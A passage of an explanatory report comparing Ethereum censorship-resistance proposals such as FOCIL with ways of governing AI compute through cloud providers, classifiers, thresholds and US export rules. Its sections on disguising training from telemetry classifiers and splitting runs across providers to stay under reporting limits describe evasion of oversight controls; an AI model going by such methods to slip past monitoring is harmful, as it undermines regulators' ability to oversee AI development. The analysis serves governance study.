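
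The impossibility result still applies to FOCIL, because FOCIL depends on most validators voting against blocks that ignore the lists. A majority determined to exclude a transaction could vote for those blocks.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein think FOCIL is weak for a different reason, which is that committee members earn nothing for listing a transaction and lose nothing for leaving it off. If all of them cared only about money, a small bribe would be enough to keep a transaction out. They estimate that keeping out an ordinary transaction currently costs an attacker about €0.10 per slot, and that bribing all 16 members would raise this to at most €1.54. Keeping it out for ten slots, or two minutes, would cost no more than €15.40.

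Their alternative, FairFIL, lets a builder leave out a transaction once but makes it publish a list of all the eligible transactions it left out. The next builder must include those transactions or lose its entire block reward. They estimate that a ten-slot delay would cost at least €141 under this rule.

These figures assume that nobody turns down a bribe on principle, whereas FOCIL needs only one of 16 members to do so. That assumption seems too pessimistic, since some validators have already given up income to avoid taking part in filtering. Bribery is also a poor model of sanctions, because a government threatens fines, which can deter even validators who would refuse a bribe, but only those within its reach. The bribery estimates are therefore more relevant to someone trying to win an auction than to the Treasury.

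### Objections to FOCIL

The legal objection is serious. *Ethereum’s 2026 “Hegota” Upgrade Aims to Hardwire Censorship Resistance with FOCIL* (Oramas, 2026) reported critics' concern that the change could create legal problems. At present, a cautious US proposer can get its blocks through relays that filter. Under FOCIL, a committee member anywhere in the world could list a payment from a North Korean hacking group that is still under sanctions, and the US proposer would have to include it or lose the block.

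One reply is that the rule lets committee members omit whatever they like from their lists. Another is that a proposer with no choice about a transaction is only forwarding it rather than selecting it. This second argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it, and OFAC could answer that nobody has to be a validator. A worried proposer could also skip its turn whenever a list contained a sanctioned transaction. This would not cost it much, because fewer than one in 50 relayed blocks contained such a transaction in the 2022–23 data.

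Other critics thought FOCIL was too complicated. Its supporters replied in *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá*, a post on a developers' forum, that prototypes already existed for 8 of the 11 programs people use to run Ethereum. Community members had built two of the prototypes.

That was good evidence that FOCIL could work on the existing network, but the developers planned to change the network at the same time. Hegotá, the upgrade due after Glamsterdam, would also introduce frame transactions, which let each account set its own rules for which transactions are valid. Under FOCIL, voters must judge whether a missing transaction was valid and should have been in the block, and custom rules make this harder. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) proposed a further standard to define which transactions the lists could cover, and said that the teams would have to test the two features together.

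### From headliner to abandoned

According to *FOCIL Breakout #24, December 2, 2025* (2025), developers had already postponed FOCIL once, leaving it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade on condition of a "credible commitment" to include it in the next one. In January, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) explained that they had wanted to keep Glamsterdam smaller and were now considering FOCIL for Hegotá.

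In February 2026, Ethereum developers chose FOCIL, a censorship resistance proposal, as a "headliner" of the coming Hegota upgrade. Peaster (2026), in *Ethereum Is Getting a Censorship Shield with EIP-7805*, reported that FOCIL was "Scheduled for Inclusion" and would be the main change to the part of Ethereum that handles agreement between validators. Headliner status was supposed to be a firm commitment. Ben Adams, a developer at the software team Nethermind, told DL News that it means "we hold the fork until it ships" (a fork here is an upgrade). DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* noted criticism that FOCIL would bring new risks for validators.

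FOCIL's position still looked secure in September. The Ethereum Foundation graded 62 proposals for Hegotá and rated two "must-ship", according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). These were evidently the two headliners, FOCIL and frame transactions. But the Foundation also set a target of December 2029 for making Ethereum safe from quantum computers, which might one day forge the signatures that control accounts. Frame transactions would help by letting accounts switch to new kinds of signature, while FOCIL would not help and needed many of the same engineers.

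In November, a group called Ethlabs proposed bringing the quantum work forward to 2027 and reconsidering FOCIL, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026). Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reported that developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá during a call on 3 December. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles and based the second article on a report by the crypto news site Unchained, so its details are less certain than those of the earlier decisions.

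By that account, two of FOCIL's designers, Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song, led the withdrawal. All six teams that write the software for processing transactions supported it. Adams said the proposal was too complex, and a contributor to Erigon, another team's software, said the current design was not ready. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said developers had never abandoned a headliner before.

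The developers still have to ratify the decision, which they plan to do on a call in the second week of December. If they ratify it, users whose transactions most builders refuse will still have to wait for a builder or proposer who chooses to include those transactions.

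## Who could refuse an AI workload or request, and what each can see

If most Ethereum builders refuse a user's transaction, the user needs only one that will include it. After an AI supplier refuses a request, finding another could be harder than this for someone who wants to train a leading model, because training can take tens of thousands of chips for months and few companies can supply them. It could be easier for someone who wants to ask a model one dangerous question, because that takes about a second of computing, which many companies can supply.

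The companies that could refuse are chip sellers, cloud providers and model providers. The biggest cloud providers, or hyperscalers, run huge data centres full of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists nine notable hyperscalers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some, such as Meta, mostly use their chips themselves. Many smaller firms also rent out chips.

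Nvidia is the best-known chip seller but not the only large one. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Among model providers, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Adding the labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

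| Role | How many matter | Identifiable firms? | What they can see | Where a refused customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum validators | About a million, but seven holders have 50.5% of the stake | Some | Every transaction in blocks they build; only the price and header of blocks they buy | The next proposer, 12 seconds later |
| Ethereum builders | Four make about 94% of the blocks | Mostly | Every transaction | Another builder, often in the next slot |
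| Ethereum relays | Eleven in the 2022–23 data | Mostly | Every transaction, but they can only reject whole blocks | A block sent through another relay |
| Chip sellers | A few large designers | Yes | The buyer and the first destination | Another seller, a reseller or a cloud provider |
| Cloud providers | Nine hyperscalers and many smaller firms | Yes | The customer, the chips, the hours and the power, but usually not the code or data | Another provider, if it has enough free chips |
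| Model providers | A few for the strongest models, many for open-weight ones | Yes | Every request and answer | Another provider within minutes, or an open-weight model |

### Fewer than validators, but not fewer than builders

Ethereum's builders usually chose the transactions, so they are a better comparison for AI's gatekeepers than its million validators are. AI's gatekeepers look far fewer and more accountable next to the validators, but there are more hyperscalers than major builders, so if refusals work better in AI, the reason won't be that there are fewer firms to persuade.

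A bigger difference is how much work a refusal creates for the customer. A refused Ethereum transaction can get into a later block without the sender doing anything, whereas a refused cloud customer has to find another provider with enough free chips, sign a contract and move its data. Free chips may also be getting scarcer, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Refusals by a few large providers could effectively shut out a customer who needs 30,000 chips, while one who needs eight would probably find them elsewhere the same day.

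Cloud providers are more accountable than builders in that governments know who they are and can order them to hand over records. They also have named customers with contracts and bills, while a builder may know only a sender's address. But outsiders can check builders much more easily. Researchers used public blocks to work out who was filtering Tornado Cash transactions, but there is no public record of the workloads that Amazon or Microsoft has turned away. If a cloud provider refused too much, or quietly kept serving a prohibited customer, the public might never find out.

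Cloud providers also have a conflict of interest that builders mostly lacked. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research happens at hyperscalers or in partnership with them. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself, while other providers would be policing some of their best customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

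Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of its chips, so that a company with no outside customers couldn't avoid the rules. That seems right, but such a rule requires an outside inspector.

### Checking who the customer is

The case for using cloud providers as gatekeepers came partly from US export controls. From October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) noted that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on banking.

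Their main argument was that a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, keeps control after the deal. The seller can choose its buyer but can't take a chip back or decide what later owners do with it. A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. Heim and Egan make a similar comparison for restrictions by country in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. A seller controls where a chip first goes but has no direct control over resale, while a cloud provider can keep restricting access by location.

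Under the scheme, providers would check any customer using more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. The government could then require providers to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim wanted to measure the amount in total operations, the multiplications and additions that chips perform. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could easily convert their bills into operations. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would cost US firms business and encourage China to develop its own supply.

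This would give cloud providers a verified name for each customer, which builders never had. But a name is of limited use when the rule concerns what the customer does. It doesn't reveal whether a well-known university is training a prohibited model, or whether a company on a watch list is just running its payroll.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues went further in 2024 and proposed four roles for cloud providers:

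- Securing means protecting data centres and networks from intruders. The authors thought existing measures were probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a state.
- Record keeping means storing information about who used which chips and for how long. Providers already do this to send out bills and detect fraud.
- Verifying means checking who customers are and whether they are doing what they say. The authors thought providers could probably identify large customers, recognise large training runs and estimate how much computing a customer had used.
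- Enforcing means limiting or ending a customer's access. Providers can easily close an account, but they couldn't block a particular AI model without looking at the customer's code or data.

The first role matters for refusal because thieves who copy a model's parameters can run it on their own chips, where the model provider can't refuse their requests.

The other three roles show which prohibitions a cloud provider could enforce. A list of banned customers is fairly easy to enforce and resembles the list of addresses that builders used. A limit on the amount of computing is also feasible. A ban on a particular model, or a particular use of it, is much harder to enforce because the provider doesn't know which model a customer is running or why.

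The information providers hold also varies in reliability. Customers can fake names, locations and other personal details, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, including who ultimately owns a company. The number of chips a customer rented is hard to fake because the provider supplied them. Power use and network traffic fall in between, because a customer can alter them by changing its software, but this would probably make the workload run more slowly.

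### One training run and one request

Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which a US executive order required developers to report training runs until January 2025. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, the run needs:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

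Finishing in 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 chips and cost about $139 million, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A provider would have to set aside a large part of a data centre, with fast connections between the chips, so it would almost certainly notice the workload.

It might not notice anything unusual if the customer was already a large AI developer, though an unknown start-up asking for 29,000 chips would attract attention. At that price, the whole run would cost about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. The run also looks less exceptional every year. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, roughly a ninefold increase by June 2026.

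A single harmful request uses far too little computation to be detected this way. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) performs about 200 billion operations per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 2×10^14 operations, or half a second of one chip's time. The training run uses as many operations as 500 billion such answers. The data centre operator also can't distinguish a request for help making a weapon from a request for a long recipe.

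Only the model provider can read the request and refuse it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI in use, likewise describes customer checks as applying to an account at the hardware level and to each request at the model level. A model provider is therefore in much the same position as an Ethereum builder, but judging whether a request is prohibited is harder than checking whether an address is on a list.

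Neither check works well when a customer rents eight chips and runs an open-weight model on them. The model's developer isn't involved. The cloud provider can end the rental, but it can't read the requests and would see a small, ordinary customer whose chips were busy.

### Telling training from other work

For large customers, the provider has to work out whether the chips are training a model, answering users' requests or doing something unrelated to AI. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible, because frontier training tended to keep many thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside. In six interviews, cloud providers told them that they often collected this sort of information already. But the evidence came mostly from standardised tests, in which classifiers reached about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned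 that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that could tell AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without seeing any code or data. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work on nine types of chip. The classifier missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others.

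How much a 3% false alarm rate matters depends on how many jobs the provider checks. If it tested 10,000 jobs that weren't training, it would wrongly flag about 306 of them. If it first used its billing records to pick out the 50 largest of these jobs, it would expect one or two false alarms and could ask those customers what they were doing. Heim and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which a provider identifies the clusters big enough to matter, asks the customers to declare their purpose, and then checks the declarations.

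The accuracy figure may not hold for frontier training, since Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips at a time. But their classifier caught at least 99.6% of the multi-chip workloads, so larger workloads may be easier to detect. Unfamiliar hardware is a bigger concern. Classifiers trained on one kind of data-centre chip were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on consumer chips were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

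Customers could also try to disguise training as something else. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy against types of disguise that were new to it, and 92.2% when the test included disguises designed with knowledge of how earlier classifiers worked. Against the hardest disguise, its accuracy was only 43%. A provider that relied on the classifier alone could therefore fail to detect training by a determined customer.

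But a disguise makes training slower. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the four disguises they tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdowns, the 10^26 run would need 40,000 to 94,000 chips to finish in 100 days instead of 29,000, so hiding from the classifier would give the customer a much bigger bill. The slowdowns could be different at that scale, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured them on a single chip with fairly small models. Still, billing records and classifiers seem to make up for each other's weaknesses quite well.

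Gargiulo and Kulp mainly addressed the case where the owner of the chips is the one under suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari's readings pass through software controlled by the owner, who could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for five seconds at a time. From these recordings, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. A cloud provider watching its customers wouldn't need the probe. The probe would be more useful to a regulator watching a company like Google, but the regulator would need access to the building and probably someone there to guard the equipment.

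The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is inference. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. A rule that covers only training would miss those gains, however well the classifier worked.

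### Privacy and encrypted computing

Cloud providers could learn much more by reading their customers' code and data, but they generally design their services so that they can't keep or inspect them. Customers want it that way. A hospital has patients' records to protect, and an AI developer may have spent billions of dollars on a model that a rival would want to copy, and some cloud providers are rivals.

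Confidential computing strengthens this separation. It keeps a customer's work inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the company running the machine can't read it. The provider couldn't filter work by its contents, but it would still see the size of the bill and the power the chips draw, so it could still enforce a limit on total computing.

The same technology could also help with enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use it to prove particular facts about a workload to a cloud provider or regulator. A developer might prove that it was running an approved version of a model without revealing the model or its users' data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought such proofs would need more technical work before customers could use them widely.

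A customer with something to hide would have no reason to volunteer a proof, so a government would have to require one and have providers refuse anyone who didn't supply it. Builders that filtered transactions did the reverse, accepting any that didn't match the sanctions list. Requiring a proof would be much harder to get around, but it would also block honest customers whose software couldn't yet produce one. The requirement seems more reasonable for a few very large clusters than for everyone who rents a chip.

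Measuring chips from the outside also creates a privacy problem, because a regulator's probe could be used to steal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to work out the design and parameters of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked nearly as well when they cut its measurements from 10 million a second to about 39,000. A slower probe may be enough to recognise training while revealing less about the model, though they did not test how much it would reveal.

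### Splitting the run among four providers

Now suppose the customer splits its 10^26-operation run equally among four cloud providers. Each supplies about 7,200 chips for 100 days and performs 2.5×10^25 operations. Each provider can see that it has a large customer, but not the other three-quarters of the run. If the rule requires providers to report customers who reach 10^26 operations, none of them would report this one.

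Researchers call this compute structuring, after breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. It used to be difficult because chips training the same model had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that need much less communication. When developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 100-day run would synchronise about 3,800 times, and the traffic between providers might not stand out.

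If a lower limit required providers to report every customer above 10^25 operations, all four would report this one, and a regulator could add up the total from their reports. The customer would then need at least 11 providers to keep every share below the limit. It could instead rent through several companies with different names, which is why the checks on ultimate ownership matter.

Combining reports fails if too much of the run goes unreported. If one of the four providers is in a country that doesn't take part, the regulator sees only 7.5×10^25 operations even after the other three pool their records, so a rule that applies at 10^26 doesn't cover the run. The regulator would need to question customers who are close to the limit.

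In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examined how a customer might split or alter its workloads and concluded that their method could detect this, given realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more cautious and expects detection to be difficult unless providers share information. These views are compatible, but together they imply that detection depends on cooperation that competing providers may be reluctant to give. Egan and Heim had already asked the US government to explain what information cloud providers could share without breaking antitrust law.

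A cloud provider can refuse a customer on its own, but in some cases it would need other providers' records to know that it should. Ethereum's builders never faced this problem, because each could filter without information from the others.

### When frontier models need less computing

All of this assumes that a dangerous model needs a large amount of computing. Governments have set thresholds on that basis. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train as posing a systemic risk, while the US executive order used 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, and argues that they should change as the technology does.

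The earlier worry was that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that point to the opposite problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations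 to train, including some that set new performance records. He credited rapid progress in algorithms.

A 10^26 threshold would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models that year, and a higher one, set to cover fewer models, would have missed even more. Better algorithms also make a run harder to notice. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third, the 29,000 chips in the example become about 9,600. A second such cut would leave about 3,200, which many more companies could supply.

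Some people read the figures as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, worried that clusters too small to monitor might already be big enough to be dangerous, or soon would be. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models needn't include the strongest ones, and that what matters is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's next large model would take about 1.5×10^27 operations. On the assumptions used above, that would take about 430,000 chips running for 100 days, which would be very hard to hide.

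Both could be right about different models. The first model with a new ability may well need an enormous cluster, so cloud providers would still have a good chance of noticing it. They would be much less likely to stop others from reaching the same level a year or two later with fewer chips. A compute threshold may therefore delay the spread of a new ability, but the length of the delay depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which cloud providers don't control.

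Lowering the threshold would help for a while. But with a threshold of 10^25 operations, providers would have to investigate many more customers, most of them harmless, because a run of that size needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. A lower threshold would also do little to distinguish between models that use similar amounts of compute but have different abilities.

Kaplan prefers to judge finished models directly. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes combining tests of what a model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems, with outside evaluators working inside the labs. A cloud provider can't learn any of this from its bills or power meters. It could still refuse to rent a large cluster to a developer who lacks the evaluators' approval, and checking for that approval would be easier than assessing the model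 itself.

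## Laws that would make cloud providers screen AI customers

Because cloud providers usually can't see what their customers are computing, US officials have based most of their rules on the customer's identity, its home country and the number of chips. They never enforced the first two rules they drafted. The third took effect on 19 November 2026 and limits the computing power that data centres outside the US can rent to Chinese companies.

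### The 2024 plan for customer checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a scheme much like the one Egan and Heim had suggested the year before. It would have required US companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including its ultimate owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

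A provider would not have had to refuse a customer for training such a model. But it would have had to turn away some customers whose identity it couldn't verify, and Commerce could have ordered it to restrict particular customers or whole countries linked to cyberattacks. Violators would have faced the penalties in the emergency powers statute used for the Tornado Cash sanctions, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

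The reports on training runs depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The identity checks were also based on an older order, so Commerce could still have required them, but it apparently didn't. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. The bill would be of little use if providers already had to report it.

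### The diffusion rule and the confusion after it

Commerce next tried to control where chips and models could go. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before Biden left office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models.

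The rule mainly bound exporters, but a cloud provider could in some cases be liable for helping if a customer trained a model on its chips and then exported the model without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask customers who trained models whether they planned to export them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It didn't formally rescind the rule for another 18 months.

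This left companies unsure which restrictions still applied, because parts of the rule had restated older ones. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, needed a licence wherever they received the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed.

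BIS had meanwhile made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, BIS considers these sales case by case. One condition is that the importer in China must vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The law firm Fenwick adds that recipients may not pass models trained on the chips to users BIS hasn't been told about. It seems optimistic to expect Chinese companies to screen other Chinese companies for the US government, particularly when BIS would struggle to check their work.

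### A bill on renting chips

US export controls did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented chips in an American data centre. The chips never leave the country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider cloud computing an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. BIS would decide which customers and chips needed a licence.

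The U.S. *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". If BIS applied that standard to cloud providers, a provider that checked a customer's identity carelessly could be liable even if it didn't know who the customer was.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Some of them also want to change it. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

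### The November 2026 rule

BIS then used its existing export powers to regulate cloud computing. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Without one, it has to refuse them or keep the computing it supplies below the "significant" level.

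The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a value of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second each, 760 chips would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs, and it also covers many companies that only run finished models.

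Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company that wanted 29,000 H100s for a 10^26-operation run would need at least 39 separate data centres to stay under the limit at each, and connecting them to train one model might make them count as one. Splitting the run to stay under the limit would be much harder than if the rule applied to each building separately.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because it thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

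An unsigned guide, Compute Law Blog, puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at $374,474. The export control statute allows a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is more, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Many data centre operators will probably worry more about their supply of chips. Those that were already serving the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

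The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in the United States. Closing that gap would probably still require the Remote Access Security Act.

| Measure | What it targets | Who would have to check or refuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers and their large training runs | US cloud providers | No sign of a final rule |
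| AI Diffusion Rule | Destinations of chips and some models | Mainly exporters | Never enforced; formally rescinded November 2026 |
| January 2026 policy on sales to China | Buyers, their remote users and how they use the chips | Exporters and importers | Adopted January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Cloud providers, if BIS makes rules | Passed the House; in the Senate at last report |
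| Cloud Security Act | Suspected misuse | Nobody; reports are voluntary | Introduced June 2026 |
| November 2026 rule | A customer's headquarters and amount of computing, plus five destinations | Exporters and data centres abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### What a sanctions list already requires

Sanctions apply to AI companies even without a special AI law. A US cloud or model provider generally may not serve anyone on the SDN List, or any company at least half owned by listed people. This covers free chatbot accounts as well as orders for 10,000 chips. Model providers often have customers' names, payment details and IP addresses. If they don't screen customers with this data, OFAC could treat them much as it treated the firm that recorded its users' IP addresses but didn't use them for screening.

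The list does nothing about a dangerous request from someone who isn't on it. It also stops harmless requests from those who are.

Cloud providers rarely announce refusals, so it's hard to know whether one has refused an AI developer because of the SDN List. They have refused other customers over sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned it, then restored service within days, after Nayara sued.

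The closest recent AI case involves a different list, the BIS Entity List of foreign parties that exporters can't supply without a licence. In November 2026 BIS added seven companies in South-East Asia that it suspected might divert AI hardware. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reported that Malaysia would advise all its data centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide services to them. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so refusing all services seems to go further than the listing requires. Some block builders were similarly overcautious when they dropped lawful Tornado Cash payments. One of the seven companies belongs to the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, so refusing to serve it could also affect Megaspeed's customers.

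### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

All of these rules use the customer's identity or location as a guide to risk. A rule aimed at dangerous training would have to cover American developers too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed such a rule on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and his own company would have to obey it.

He called his plan an "early outline" of legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The plan would also limit the use of AI to build better AI and the pace of frontier development generally. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises Axios's reporting, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.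 The government could block training or releases.

The plan puts the main duties on developers, not cloud providers. But if a developer ignored an order to stop, the government could tell the developer's cloud provider to cut off service. That would work less well against a company like Google, which owns its data centres.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Rules that require expensive audits do tend to favour large companies, but this is a better argument for exempting small developers than for leaving the largest ones alone. Sacks also had a broader objection, suggesting in September that fears about AI were overblown and becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

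Other critics distrust Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A government power to block training would partly answer him, if officials had enough expertise of their own and didn't just rely on what the companies told them.

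The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a US power to block training would mostly give other countries time to catch up, though it could still stop a particularly reckless project.

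Like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits, so the "chilly reception" outside Anthropic that Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* seems too strong a description. The plan's prospects will improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House may resist.

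### How the rules compare with the Tornado Cash sanctions

The November 2026 BIS rule names data centres as the companies that must act, sets a numerical limit and gives a deadline, whereas OFAC never told block builders whether they had to filter. But builders could easily check addresses against OFAC's list, while BIS has no complete list of companies with a Chinese parent. A data centre has to trace the ownership itself, possibly through several holding companies. Some details of the rule may change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

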